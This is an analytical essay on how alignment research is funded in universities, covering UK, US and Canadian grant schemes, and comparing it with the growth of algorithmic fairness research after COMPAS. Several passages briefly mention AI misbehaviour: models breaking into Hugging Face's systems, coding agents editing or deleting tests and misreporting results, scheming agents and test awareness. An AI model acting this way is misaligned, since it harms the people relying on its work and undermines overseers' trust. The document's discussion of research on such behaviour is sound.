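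Several professors came from outside machine learning. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are economists who study how rules and information affect people's behaviour. They plan to apply this to AI systems, which differ usefully from people because a designer can decide what an AI remembers. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are working on the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts a model's parameters during training. Researchers can't easily predict which of many possible solutions an ordinary optimiser will reach. Silverstein had already helped develop one that reaches solutions with known probabilities, and the grant will pay to test it at a larger scale. If it works, developers might be able to make training more likely to produce an aligned model than one with a simpler, misaligned solution.

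Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes two more Stanford projects. Ben Van Roy will try to build a general mathematical model of how training could produce a misaligned AI that poses a catastrophic risk. John Duchi, a statistician, leads a study of what data an AI needs in order to reflect people's honest preferences.

Canada's share of the programme went to four professors, who each received $165,000 for one year with the possibility of a second (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). Bei Jiang, at the University of Alberta, will adapt statistical tools for rare events to estimate the rate of model failures that are too rare for ordinary testing to reveal. The physicist Yonatan Kahn, at Toronto, will train models on simulated particle-physics data. He knows which hidden quantities produced the data, so he can check whether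 a model has learned them. Of the other two projects, one studies safety guarantees for groups of AI agents, and the other studies whether corrective training after release can be trusted.

These projects count against the prediction that academics would choose only benchmarks and attacks. Van Roy's topic is one that sceptics expected universities to avoid, and at least four of the ten projects are mainly theoretical. But the institute asked for neglected topics and rejected more than nine in ten applications, so the mix reflects its choices as well as the academics'. The awards show that some academics will do such work if funded, but not what most would choose.

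### The missing second round

In February 2026 the government promised a second round that summer, and in March UK AISI still told applicants to expect it in *Our priority research areas*. By August the institute was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason for the change. Several people who had worked on the fund left to start Resolution, which opened in June, but their departure may be unrelated to the change.

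A missed funding round matters more than a rejected conference paper, which its author can soon submit elsewhere. The 41 teams that had written full proposals had no later round to enter, and neither did a professor who had spent the spring preparing to apply for the first time. Professors usually need to know by winter whether they can pay a new student the following autumn, so a funding delay of a few months can push back a student's start by a year.

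The institute has run two smaller schemes. UK AISI's *Grants* describes the Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025 with grants of £50,000 to £200,000. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* reports a total of £5 million, enough for at least 25 projects. The published timetable allows about ten weeks from first application to decision, much faster than most public grants. However, the institute pays monthly in arrears, after recipients report on agreed milestones, which suits research with predictable steps better than attempts at a proof that may fail. Its Systemic Safety Grants supported 20 projects on how society can withstand failures of AI, a topic in AI safety more than alignment. One, at the University of Leeds, studies cooperation between AI agents that run telecommunications networks.

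### AI Forge

NSF and DARPA, the military research agency, sponsor the American programme, AI Forge. It covers interpretability, adversarial robustness and control, which here means tools that keep a model within set limits and provide evidence that it has stayed there. Staff from eight leading AI companies and AI officers from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies helped choose 15 research challenges in these areas. NSF says the sponsors will revisit the challenges every six months.

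The case for public money is that companies neglect problems with no immediate commercial use. NSF and DARPA want AI that is reliable in high-stakes settings, understandable to its operators, and secure against adversaries. Universities that work on these problems would get access to powerful models, computing and expertise that they lack.

AI Forge could have its largest effect on control, the subject of only 9 of the 2,328 safety papers that the public tracker found at the main conferences. Two papers each from five funded projects would more than double that number. Interpretability and robustness already attract many academics, so funding is more likely to change what people study within those fields, for example by moving them from explaining small models to explaining systems a military operator might use.

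Nearly 130 organisations answered the first request for information, according to DARPA's *AI Forge*. GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, a guide from the company that runs the programme's website, listed 129 universities in late August but no active projects. The nonprofit Riverside Research administers the competition, which works as follows:

1. A university joins the forum and submits one five-page summary on one challenge.
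2. A council drawn from the sponsoring agencies chooses which teams may present their ideas at a "Pitch Day".
3. The council selects the winners, and Riverside Research negotiates a contract with each.
4. The team works for 12 months and demonstrates its results to the council.

DARPA originally described projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more, a range that *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* repeated on LessWrong. The first competition capped budgets at $1.5 million, apparently per project, and counted cloud computing separately. It had closed by late August, when GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum* listed no dates for the next one. DARPA expects to make several awards a year, and six at the cap would cost $9 million. Most of the 129 universities will therefore receive nothing in any given year.

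The rules also limit who can use AI Forge to enter alignment. Each university may submit only one summary per round, so a young professor who wants to change subject must win an internal contest, probably against colleagues with longer records. Only US citizens and permanent residents can lead a project. Foreign researchers without permanent residency can take part if the organisers approve them before the pitch, and all foreign participants, including permanent residents, must file extra forms. American machine-learning groups rely heavily on students from abroad, so these requirements could affect many teams.

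Revising the challenges every six months keeps the programme close to the technology, which is sensible given how fast the companies are progressing. But that schedule is harder to fit into a doctorate. A student who starts on one challenge in the autumn could find that the sponsors have replaced it before the first paper is ready. The student can still finish the work, but the group can't count on a second award to continue it.

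Military purposes will put some academics off, and they are a practical example of Ball and Hackemann's worry that control methods serve whoever holds the model. But AI Forge expects teams to publish their work under permissive open-source licences, so a method developed for an intelligence agency would also be available to a hospital or a critic of the government.

### Earlier and smaller schemes

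NSF had a safety programme before AI Forge. In 2023 it awarded $10.9 million to 11 projects under Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, which it ran with Open Philanthropy and the foundation Good Ventures. The average grant was about $1 million, compared with roughly $600,000 for the Alignment Project.

Most of that money did not go to alignment as safety organisations understand it. According to NSF's descriptions, the projects included a monitor for self-driving cars and home robots, a way to test power systems under rare conditions, and several kinds of reinforcement learning with safety guarantees. Only two of the 11 were clearly about generative AI. One, at Harvard, aimed to give mathematical assurance that systems like ChatGPT would not stray from their intended behaviour. The other, at UCLA and the University of Illinois, aimed to check and enforce limits on what such models write.

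The commenter who replied to the 2023 forecast had predicted this result, expecting new money to favour traditional work on safe autonomous systems. It came about partly because researchers applied when ChatGPT was new and few had built a programme around language models. The call also covered all "learning-enabled systems", so a robotics group could apply without changing direction. The Alignment Project asked narrower questions and received more projects on alignment. The wording of a call seems to matter at least as much as the size of the fund.

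The Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, a British research agency, funds work on mathematical ways of specifying what makes an AI system safe and proving that it is. Its teams include experts in formal verification and in category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*. Few machine-learning departments teach either subject, so the programme brings in mathematicians and computer scientists who might otherwise have no reason to meet alignment researchers.

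Industry has its own scheme, the AI Safety Fund. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports more than $5 million in grants to 11 recipients. They include the nonprofit Apollo Research, which is building monitors to detect scheming agents, and the California Institute of Technology, which is developing a way to detect dangerous proteins. The calls covered biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content, so alignment research has to compete with other safety work for this money.

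At the smallest scale, Max Harms runs the Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports work on AI systems that accept correction from people. *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work* (Harms, 2026) announced $48,000 in prizes, after $27,000 in July, and a plan to give more than $60,000 in December. Rubi Hudson received $14,000 for a method of constructing goals that accept updates. About two dozen researchers shared the money from the two rounds.

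Prizes for finished work have an advantage for slow, theoretical problems because the funder can read the result instead of guessing in advance whether a two-year study will succeed. The researcher bears the risk instead, which is easier for a tenured professor than for a student who needs a stipend now. Harms hopes to make the prizes large and regular enough for people to plan around them. At $75,000 for two dozen people, they average about $3,000 each, which is a welcome bonus but too little to justify a career change.

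General AI research attracts much more money than alignment research. In June 2026, AI laboratories at Oxford and University College London received £60 million, more than twice the Alignment Project's total for 60 teams around the world (Saran, 2026, *Oxford and UCL labs receive £60m AI funding boost*). A professor at either university who wants to work on alignment may find it easier to do so quietly with general AI funding than to win an alignment grant.

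The large response to AI Forge may partly reflect applicants' anxiety about general science funding. In 2025 the White House proposed cutting NSF's budget by more than half. Congress kept most of the money, but the threat gave American professors a strong reason to look for other sources. When ordinary grants are scarce or uncertain, more people apply to any new fund, including some with little interest in its subject.

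### How a grant changes what people study

A professor who receives an alignment grant often hires or reassigns a student to apply an existing method to a new question, but rarely changes research subject. The student learns the alignment literature, the group's later papers cite it, and the group has results to show when it applies again. Whether the group continues this work depends on whether another grant is available.

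The awards fit this pattern. Silverstein is using an optimiser she had already helped to develop, Jiang is using the statistics of rare events, and the economists are using the theory of incentives. This is a cheap way to bring new ideas into alignment, because the funder pays for a year or two of work and benefits from decades of expertise. It also lets professors return easily to their old subjects when the money ends.

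Grants are less effective at producing larger changes in what established scientists study, according to research cited by Xiang and colleagues. A fund that wants alignment specialists may therefore do better to support people who have already chosen the subject or who are too early in their careers to have settled on another.

According to the ELLIS Institute, the grant in Tübingen pays five researchers to work full time for two years on test awareness, a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it. Two of the three group leaders had arrived in autumn 2025, and one of them, Maksym Andriushchenko, had founded a group on AI safety and alignment. The grant allowed new groups to grow quickly, and no one had to be persuaded to change direction. The five researchers are likely to leave with experience that other alignment groups want.

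The Alignment Project offers an unusually good chance to measure the effect of its grants. The institute helped 101 teams write full proposals and funded 60. In 2030, someone could compare the later papers of the weakest funded teams with those of the strongest unfunded ones, which were probably of similar quality. If both groups were still publishing on alignment, the teams would have worked on it without the grants, which would support the forecast that academics will enter the field in large numbers. If neither were, the grants would have produced some useful papers but few lasting careers, which would suggest that most of the 800 applicants were interested mainly in the money.

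### Short grants and permanent posts

Most of these grants are shorter than a doctorate. AI Forge and the British systemic safety projects last 12 months, the Canadian awards last one or two years, and the Tübingen grant lasts two. A professor can use such money for a postdoc or for a student who already has other support, but a new doctoral student needs several more years of guaranteed funding. Short grants therefore help people already in the field more than they help train new ones.

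A rough calculation shows that funders can support many researchers for a short time or a few permanently. If each of 60 grants paid for five people for two years, as in Tübingen, £27 million would support 300 researchers at £45,000 each per year. That would cover a doctoral student in many countries, but probably not an experienced researcher and the university's overheads. If a university instead invested the £27 million and spent 4% of it each year, a common rate for endowments, it would have £1.08 million a year, enough for about seven permanent professorships at £150,000 each.

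In the first two years, seven professors would do far less research than 300 people. But they would still be there after the grants ended, teaching courses, sitting on hiring committees and applying for ordinary grants to pay for students. If each produced one doctoral graduate a year from the fifth year onwards, they would have trained about 110 specialists after 20 years. They could also write letters for newcomers and review their papers.

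The better choice depends mainly on how soon very capable AI will arrive. A funder who expects it by 2029 should pay for researchers now, since a professor appointed next year would barely have graduated a student by then. A funder who expects the problem to last for decades should fund professorships. A funder who is unsure could offer to pay a new professor's salary for several years if the university agreed to pay it afterwards. That would cost much less than an endowment, and the university's agreement would be good evidence that it took the subject seriously.

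### Dependence on one funder

Specialist philanthropic funding for academic safety research comes largely from Open Philanthropy. In the tracker of the main conferences, 120 safety papers credit it, and 10 credit the next philanthropic funder. Open Philanthropy also helped fund NSF's 2023 programme, so its influence extends to funding that appears to be public.

A single large funder can move quickly and support strange ideas, but its judgement about which problems matter becomes the field's judgement. If its staff lose interest in a topic, researchers have few similar funders to turn to. The same organisation granted Resolution $160 million, about 13 times what Transformer estimated it gave to technical alignment projects in 2024. One decision to prefer institutes could therefore outweigh many years of grants to professors.

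Only part of the field depends on this funding. The 120 papers are about 5% of the safety papers in the tracker. Some of the rest had support from companies or from funders that the tracker did not list, and many probably relied on general university money and science agencies. If Open Philanthropy's successor stopped funding universities, most work on jailbreaks and interpretability would continue. The losses would be in subjects that ordinary agencies do not yet support, such as agent foundations, where a handful of papers a year may depend on a few grants.

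Small funds help only a little. Harms warns that his prizes represent "only my single perspective", and he deliberately passed over several of the subject's best-known thinkers to reward less established people. Another fund of the same size would still be useful if someone with different tastes ran it.

The Alignment Project spreads the risk more widely because 16 governments, companies and charities back it. But they all gave through one institute, and when the institute decided against a second round, applicants lost access to the whole pool. The members can still make their own grants, as ARIA does, but a professor would have to apply to each one separately.

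## What happened when universities took up algorithmic fairness

Algorithmic fairness is the study of how to detect and reduce discrimination by automated decision systems. It is the closest precedent for a large academic move into alignment, since both fields study the gap between what a machine-learning system optimises and what people want from it. Almost no academics worked on fairness in 2011. By 2018 the field had its own conference, and between 2020 and 2025 about one in forty papers at ten leading AI conferences dealt with fairness.

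### From a theory paper to a conference

The first influential definition came from theoretical computer science. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) proposed that anyone who sorts people, such as a lender or a university, should treat similar people similarly. Someone first has to decide how different any two people are for that purpose, on a scale from 0 to 1. The lender's system then gives each person a probability of approval, and two people's probabilities may not differ by more than the distance between them. If two applicants are 0.1 apart, one can have a 60% chance and the other 55%, but not 45%. Within that limit, the lender can use whichever probabilities suit it best, and a computer can find them efficiently.

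The rule generalises differential privacy, a mathematical definition of privacy that Cynthia Dwork helped create, so the team could reuse methods they already knew. They conceded that justifying the distances between people was one of the hardest parts. Companies took part in the subject from the start, since three of the five worked at Microsoft or IBM and the other two were Toronto professors who did some of the work while visiting Microsoft.

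The data scientist Cathy O'Neil left a job in 2011 to study these questions, and recalled on her blog, mathbabe, that hardly anyone else seemed to be thinking about them at the time (*Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models*, 2014). She was writing about a well-attended workshop held in Montreal in December 2014 as part of the conference now called NeurIPS. Moritz Hardt, one of Dwork's co-authors, had organised it with Solon Barocas. According to NeurIPS's *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, the workshop responded to a White House report that had asked for more technical expertise to stop discrimination by automated systems. One of the workshop's questions for researchers was "What are meaningful formal fairness properties?"

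The scandal came in May 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an investigation of COMPAS, software that scores how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. ProPublica obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced new charges within two years. COMPAS rated 44.9% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend as higher risk, against 23.5% of the white ones. It rated 47.7% of the white defendants who did reoffend as lower risk, against 28.0% of the Black ones. Race was not among the software's 137 questions. Its maker, Northpointe, disputed the analysis, and ProPublica put the data online for anyone to download.

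Academics responded within months. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan posted a theorem about the dispute in September, and Alexandra Chouldechova of Carnegie Mellon posted a related result in October. By autumn 2017 the subject was being taught, and Narayanan's *Annotated reading list for COS 597E* (2017) set out nine modules on fairness in machine learning. The first full conference, FAT\* (now FAccT), met in New York in February 2018 and grew out of several earlier workshops (Benthall, *Critical reflections on FAT\* 2018*).

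### Why both sides could be right about COMPAS

Northpointe defended COMPAS with a different measure. Among the people COMPAS rated high risk, about the same share of Black and white defendants went on to reoffend. ProPublica's figures and Northpointe's were both correct, and a short calculation shows why.

Suppose a tool flags some people as high risk. Its precision is the share of flagged people who reoffend, its true-positive rate is the share of reoffenders it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders it flags. A group's base rate is the share of its members who reoffend. In the table, the tool has a precision of 0.8 and a true-positive rate of 0.6 in both groups, but the groups' base rates differ.

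| | Group with a 50% base rate | Group with a 20% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffenders | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders flagged (60%) | 300 | 120 |
| Everyone flagged (80% of them reoffenders) | 375 | 150 |
| People flagged wrongly | 75 | 30 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False-positive rate | 75 ÷ 500 = 15% | 30 ÷ 800 = 3.75% |

An innocent person in the first group is four times as likely to receive a high-risk label, even though the tool is equally precise and equally good at finding reoffenders in both groups. The revised version of the October paper, Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general formula:

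false-positive rate = (base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)) × ((1 − precision) ÷ precision) × true-positive rate

If a tool is equally precise for two groups with different base rates, its false-positive and true-positive rates cannot both be equal across the groups. A designer can remove one inequality only by creating another. The tool could lower the first group's false-positive rate to 3.75%, wrongly flagging only about 19 of its members, by becoming 94% precise for that group while remaining 80% precise for the other. Or it could stay 80% precise for both and catch only 15% of the first group's reoffenders instead of 60%.

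In the Florida data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If COMPAS had equal precision and equal true-positive rates for both groups, those base rates would make the false-positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. ProPublica found a ratio of 1.9. COMPAS also flagged 72% of Black reoffenders and only 52% of white ones, so unequal base rates explain much but not all of the gap.

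Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a version of this result for tools that give each person a probability instead of a yes or no. They wanted the scores to be calibrated, so that 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 in each group reoffend. They also wanted the average score of reoffenders to be the same in both groups, and the average score of people who do not reoffend to be the same in both groups.

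The core of the argument has three steps. In these steps, y is the average score of reoffenders, x is the average score of everyone else, and p is a group's base rate.

1. If the scores are calibrated, the group's average score equals its base rate, so p·y + (1 − p)·x = p.
2. Rearranging gives x = (1 − y) × p ÷ (1 − p).
3. If x and y are the same in both groups, p must be too, unless the tool predicts perfectly, with y = 1 and x = 0.

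Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a tool can come close to meeting all three conditions only if it predicts almost perfectly or the base rates are nearly equal. The result applies equally to judges who estimate risk without software.

COMPAS was unusually well suited to academic research. The dispute was in the news, the data were free, and a researcher could analyze them on a laptop. Nothing had to stay secret, and the main result fitted on one page. Someone who already knew statistics or theory could finish a paper within months. Researchers were still publishing on the limits of fairness criteria a decade later, as in *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026).

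### The grants came later

NSF and Amazon announced the largest dedicated American programme in 2019, after the conference. They expected to spend $7.6 million on six to nine projects in the first round. According to Nextgov's *How NSF and Amazon Are Collectively Tackling Artificial Intelligence-Based Bias* (2021), NSF and Amazon each planned to contribute about $10 million over three years, and applications grew after the first call. NSF lowered the size of awards in the last round to match the expected demand (NSF 2021). The second round funded 11 projects and the third 13.

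NSF had funded some fairness research before 2019, but this $20 million programme came after the scandal, the theorems, the first course and the first conference, so its money went to a community that already existed. The Alignment Project is considerably larger, and several of its recipients were new to alignment. If fairness is a guide, money can enlarge a field more easily than it can start one, and alignment funders are partly trying to start one.

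The terms also affected what kind of research the programme funded. NSF (2019) required the lead researcher to have expertise in computer science and every project to show "computational innovation". The topics it would fund included proofs that fairness criteria conflict, the first of which had appeared three years earlier. A sociologist who wanted to study how judges use risk scores would have needed a computer scientist to lead the project and a new computing method to qualify for funding.

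### Growth after 2020

Silva and Oduro counted papers on AI ethics, a wider category than fairness. Fairness and discrimination make up 42% of these papers and privacy 23%, and the rest cover subjects such as misinformation, regulation and auditing. Ethics papers at the ten conferences they studied rose from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025. The conferences nearly tripled in size, so ethics stayed at 5–7% of all papers. If the share had stayed at its 2020 level, the conferences would have accepted about 920 ethics papers in 2025, which means their growth explains about two-thirds of the increase.

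The share of ethics papers that appeared at the three ethics conferences fell from 40% in 2020–22 to 32% in 2023–25, even though FAccT grew from 70 papers to 206. Some FAccT members had feared that a separate conference would isolate people concerned with values from the rest of computer science, and the falling share counts against this.

But almost half the ethics papers at the large conferences NeurIPS and ICML are about privacy, which has exact definitions and a long mathematical tradition. Work on accountability, regulation and the participation of affected people appears mostly at FAccT and a similar conference, AIES. The general machine learning conferences seem to have accepted the kinds of ethics research that most resembled what they already published. Sceptics of academic alignment research expect the same to happen with alignment.

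The counts begin two years after the first conference, so they probably miss the fastest growth. Fairness has kept a steady share since then, even though it is no longer new. The subject may have reached its natural size. Safety papers overtook ethics papers in 2025, so language models may also have drawn newcomers elsewhere.

### Criticisms of fairness research

Much of the criticism came from researchers in the field. In *Four Years of FAccT*, Laufer, Jain and colleagues (2022), most of whom belonged to the field, classified the 224 papers that the conference published between 2018 and 2021. They also emailed a survey to 918 authors, reviewers and organisers, and 60 replied.

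#### Datasets and definitions

Of the 75 papers that used a ready-made dataset, 14 used Adult Income (American census records), 13 used COMPAS and 8 used German Credit, which dates from 1994. These three datasets appear in at most 47% of the 75 papers, since some may have used more than one. Only 23 papers in the whole collection used original data. A method that makes lending fairer on thirty-year-old German records may not work for a present-day bank's customers, and testing it on the same records as everyone else won't show whether it does.

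The complaint is less serious for FAccT as a whole, because only about 6% of its papers used COMPAS and many used no dataset. It probably applies more to the large machine-learning conferences, which rely more on shared benchmarks, but Laufer and colleagues did not study those.

They also found that 69% of the papers dealt with fairness, mostly with unequal outcomes between groups. Few examined whether a decision procedure was fair, for example whether a defendant could challenge a score. Work on accountability mostly proposed auditing tools and industry standards, with little on regulation.

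#### The abstraction traps

The best-known criticism of the mathematical approach is *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), by Andrew Selbst, danah boyd and colleagues. They argued that computer scientists go wrong when they treat a decision system as a component that they can study apart from the people around it, and they described five "traps". COMPAS can illustrate each of them:

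- Framing: a researcher makes the scores fair but ignores what the judge does with them.
- Portability: a county adopts a tool that someone built and tested for a different place.
- Formalism: a formula replaces an argument about what fairness means, which courts and the public may want to keep having.
- Ripple effects: the tool changes how judges, police or defendants behave, so the original test no longer describes its effects.
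- Solutionism: nobody asks whether the court needed a tool at all.

The impossibility theorems are open to the framing criticism because they take base rates as given. The Florida data record new charges rather than new crimes. If the police arrest Black people more often for the same behaviour, part of the difference in base rates comes from policing, and a perfectly calibrated tool would pass that difference on to the judge. The theorems remain true, but someone could wrongly use them to conclude that unequal error rates are unavoidable.

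Silva and Oduro are much more sympathetic to ethics research than to safety research, but they accept that ethics work has often fallen into such traps.

#### Effects on deployed systems

Respondents to Laufer and colleagues' survey rated algorithm development highly for intellectual merit, but lower for its benefit to society and as a priority for future work. They thought FAccT research had done the most good in criminal justice, hiring and health care, and less in education and advertising. Several complained that researchers made small improvements to technologies without asking whether anyone should use them. The survey received 60 replies, 6.5% of those invited, so it is a weak guide to the whole community. It also measured opinions about impact rather than impact itself.

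Silva and Oduro's counts support the complaint better. Only 4.9% of ethics papers include an audit, and 4.8% use evidence from a deployed system. Safety papers do either much less often, but most fairness research still has not involved examining a system in use.

#### Company money

Survey respondents also worried about the influence of technology companies, which could use the least demanding parts of the research to make their products look legitimate. One respondent wrote that some questions are hard to ask inside a company.

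The NSF–Amazon programme had safeguards against this, since NSF alone chose the winners through its usual review. Amazon still offered to advise them, and one of the two annual project meetings took place in Seattle, its home city. NSF's *Supporting the Foundation of Fairness in AI* explained the partnership by pointing to companies' data, computing capacity and knowledge of how people use AI. The grants did pay for some scrutiny of industry, including a project awarded in 2021 that organises members of the public to find bias in AI systems (NSF, 2021). Most of the 13 projects in the last round have titles about algorithms, models or theory, while one concerns the risk scores that a juvenile justice system uses (NSF, 2022). The list suggests that the programme favoured technical work, but its requirement for computational innovation would have had that effect without Amazon.

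#### Politics

Fairness research has also become politically vulnerable. In April 2025, NSF announced that it had ended grants that did not fit its priorities, such as those on diversity, equity and inclusion. Silva and Oduro write that attacks on research even loosely connected to that subject may tempt people to abandon work on racial harm. Their counts don't measure the damage from the cuts, because researchers had done most of the work in the 2025 papers before the cuts began. Any decline would appear in 2026 or later.

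### What the research changed

The best reply to these criticisms is the record of audits. *Gender Shades*, which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru presented at the first Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency, tested three companies' software for guessing a person's gender from a photograph. The software was wrong for up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. A follow-up by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini, *Actionable Auditing* (2019), found that all three companies had released new versions, which cut the error rates for darker-skinned women by 18 to 30 percentage points. Two companies that the first audit had left out, one of them Amazon, still had error rates of 31% and 23% for the same group. The comparison covers only five companies, but it is good evidence that the audit caused the improvement.

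Another audit, by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues (2019), examined software that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The software predicted each patient's future medical costs as a stand-in for how ill they were. Because less money is spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same illnesses, it underestimated Black patients' needs. The team calculated that correcting this would raise the Black share of automatically chosen patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. Alignment researchers would recognise the error, since the software had optimised the wrong target well. The team found it by comparing the scores with patients' health records, which most university groups could not have obtained.

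Lawmakers have also taken up auditing. Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law requiring employers who use automated tools to screen job candidates to get an independent bias audit each year and publish a summary. Auditors compare how often the tool selects people of different races and sexes. The test resembles one in American hiring guidelines from 1978, so fairness researchers probably contributed more to the demand for audits than to the method. Compliance seems poor. Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024) looked for audit reports from 391 employers and found 18. The law lets employers judge whether it covers their tools, so nobody can tell how many of the others broke it.

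A less visible benefit of the theorems was that, after 2016, a company could no longer settle an argument about bias by showing that its tool met one reasonable definition of fairness, because a critic could ask about the others. Kleinberg and colleagues did not recommend a definition. Someone still has to choose one, depending on which mistakes matter most.

### Comparing fairness with alignment

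Alignment has had scandals too, such as when OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems. But companies usually decide how much outsiders see of their models' misbehaviour, whereas ProPublica let its readers download the COMPAS data. *ImpossibleBench* is closer to the COMPAS case, because anyone with a modest budget can repeat the experiment. A journalist or public institute that published a large set of real agent logs, including ordinary ones, might do more to draw academics into alignment than another grant round of the same cost.

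A fairness criterion is a ratio between counts of people, so a student can calculate it on the first day. Alignment has similar measures for particular behaviors, such as how often a model edits its tests, but none for how dangerous a very capable system would be. Fairness research suggests that academics can begin without agreeing on a definition, since its best-known result is that reasonable definitions conflict. A proof that two appealing forms of oversight cannot work together might draw theorists to alignment in the same way. But easy measurement may also narrow what a field studies, since fairness researchers kept working on unequal outcomes between groups partly because those were easy to measure.

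Fairness researchers could use the German Credit dataset for decades, which kept their work cheap but narrow. Findings about a language model may lose their relevance when its successor appears a few months later. Alignment researchers are therefore less likely to spend thirty years on one dataset, but they have to keep paying for new experiments. The 2016 fairness theorems required little more than researchers' time, whereas training experiments on large models are expensive. Some alignment theory is just as cheap, but it has produced few results as clean as those theorems.

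Companies have much stronger reasons to care about alignment than about fairness. An unfair hiring tool can still sell well, and the people it harms are usually not its customers, but a coding agent that deletes tests or misreports its results annoys the people who pay for it. Amazon's $10 million for fairness was therefore a small contribution to a subject at the edge of its business, while AI companies employ large alignment teams of their own. Company interest brings alignment more money and better tools, but it also gives professors more reason to leave universities than fairness researchers had.

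Algorithmic fairness differs from alignment in some important ways that limit the comparison. Laws against discrimination existed long before the algorithms, so fairness researchers could rely on lawyers, regulators and civil rights groups who already agreed that the harm was real. Alignment has no comparable body of law, and many academics doubt its worst predictions. An audit of COMPAS also provides direct evidence about the system that affects defendants, whereas an experiment on a current model provides only indirect evidence about a more capable one.

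Politics currently favours alignment, at least in the United States. In 2025 NSF cut research it associated with diversity, and in 2026 it sponsored AI Forge. That could change, particularly if the public comes to see alignment as a way to decide which opinions an AI may express.

The most important difference between fairness and alignment may be how much time researchers have. A little over six years passed between *Fairness Through Awareness* and the first FAT\* conference, and nearly twelve before New York began to enforce its hiring law. The delay did harm in the case of discrimination, but later researchers could still find and correct old mistakes. Someone who expects very capable AI by 2030 cannot count on a field that takes that long to mature.
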